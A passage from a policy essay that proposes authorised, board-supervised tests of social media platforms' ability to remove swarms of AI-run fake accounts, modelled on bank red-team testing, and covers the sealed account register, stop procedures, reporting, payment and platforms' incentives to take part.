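The team then lists every account in a register before the account first posts. The board keeps the register sealed and gives the platform only its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The platform can't read the register from the hash, but if anyone later adds or removes an account, the register's new hash won't match the platform's copy. This stops a manipulator from adding his own accounts to the register after the platform catches them, and stops the researchers from quietly dropping accounts that would spoil their result.

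Participants in bank tests refer to the bank by a code name so that a leaked document won't identify it. The register could similarly list the research team under a code, while the board stores its members' names elsewhere. That would help protect the researchers if a hostile government demanded the register.

The plan caps the test at six weeks and five posts a day for each account. Bank tests must last at least 12 weeks because attackers need time to make progress, but a platform test needs a maximum length. Six weeks should be enough to produce a useful removal rate, though it can't show whether a swarm could survive for a year.

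The team, the board or the platform can stop the test. One person at the platform knows a test is under way and how to reach the board, but does not have the register. The test stops if an account contacts an outsider, if an agent posts something outside the plan, or if the board learns of a serious unforeseen risk. One switch shuts down all the agents, much as bank testers must be able to shut down their tools.

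The contact at the platform also has to keep staff from treating the test as a real attack. A platform that finds 30 connected accounts may think it has found a foreign operation, and its staff could publicly accuse the wrong country or call the police. Bank control teams have to prevent similar mistakes by holding back reports that a real attack would require them to send to outsiders. Before staff take such a step, the platform's contact could ask the board whether particular accounts belong to the test. The board should record each question, since a platform could otherwise uncover the whole test by asking about every account it suspected.

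After six weeks, the team switches off the agents, and the board gives the platform the register. The accounts stay in place but inactive for two weeks so that the platform's staff can examine them. The team then deletes the remaining accounts and any data it has collected about outsiders.

The defenders learn about the test as soon as the board releases the register. As in the bank tests, they write their own report of what they noticed and why they did or didn't act. Nobody else should need debriefing, but the team sends an explanation to anyone who came across the test accounts by accident. A test in an existing forum would need more, including consent from the moderators and sometimes from the users.

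The team sends its private report to the platform within four weeks of the end of the test. It then has 90 days to publish the result, along with the platform's reply if there is one. If the platform removed 180 of the 360 accounts, the public would learn that it removed about half, with a margin of 10 percentage points, but not which traits helped the others avoid removal. The whole process takes about six months, roughly half as long as a bank test can take.

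A team that follows its plan keeps its legal protection even if something goes wrong. If it opens accounts that are not in the register, it loses protection only for those accounts. This is fairer than letting the platform cancel all protection over a small mistake, and it gives the team a reason to keep the register complete.

### What should payment reward?

Bug bounties can pay well. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a conference talk (Longpre, 2024), put Google's payments at more than $12 million a year. But bounties pay for individual flaws, so they don't suit findings such as a platform's removal rate.

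Housing and banking avoid this problem by paying for the work. Banks pay testers under contract, as the Justice Department does with the private groups it uses. The rules for federally funded housing tests forbid a financial interest in the result but allow people to recover damages for a real injury.

The board could pay a research team the same flat fee for a platform test whether the platform removed 5% of the accounts or 95%. It might pay half when it approves the plan and half when the team delivers its data and report. It should also pay a team that stops early for a good reason, because otherwise the researchers would lose money by using the stop procedure. The money could come from the platforms, but the board should hold it and choose who receives it.

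This fee rewards careful measurement but gives researchers no reason to explain why accounts survived. The board could offer a separate prize for that, judged by independent reviewers who can see the full method. Their judgment would be a better basis for the prize than an improvement in the platform's removal rate, because even a test with 360 accounts could miss an improvement of ten percentage points. If the board commissions a second test to check for improvement, a different team should run it, since the original researchers would want their advice to look successful.

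None of the sources proposes a payment scheme for tests of this kind, so these details are illustrations too.

### Why would a platform join?

Market pressure alone will probably not be enough. Platforms may profit from fake activity, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that users often can't recognize sophisticated bots, so they can't leave for a platform with fewer of them. The same researchers expect platforms to act if users leave in large numbers, but to look for a profitable balance instead of trying to remove every bot.

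A platform with decent defenses would still benefit from independent testing, because advertisers would trust an independently measured removal rate more than the company's own figures. TikTok has already cited its improved result in the NATO-accredited center's experiment. Publishing audited figures on bot traffic, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest, would let advertisers compare platforms.

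Joining would also make tests less disruptive. Outsiders already test platforms without permission, and a company may learn about a test from a journalist. A company that joined would get the private report 90 days before publication, a say in the general limits, and someone to call if its staff mistook the test for an attack.

Banks also don't have to repeat a test for each EU country, because a regulator's certificate that the test met the European standard allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the result. A platform that operates in many countries might welcome a test that several regulators agreed to recognize. The EU's required audits would be an obvious place to start.

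These benefits are unlikely to persuade a platform that expects a terrible result, and X's lawsuits suggest that some companies would rather fight their critics. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose enforcing rules on detecting swarms by removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. Governments could extend that penalty to platforms that refuse tests. This would hurt those platforms, but it would also give a lot of power to the companies that run the stores and markets. Google, for instance, runs a major app store and a huge advertising business, and its YouTube service competes with the platforms it would be punishing.

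It would probably be a mistake to begin with a legal duty to accept closed tests, although such a duty would be fairer, provided that the regulator enforcing it did not choose individual targets. European banks had a voluntary framework before DORA made testing compulsory for many of them, so the drafters of the binding rules could use what they had learned from earlier tests, including how long an attack needs to last. Nobody has comparable experience with platforms. A few voluntary tests would at least show how strongly removals cluster within groups, which a legislature would need to know before deciding how many fake accounts a platform must accept.
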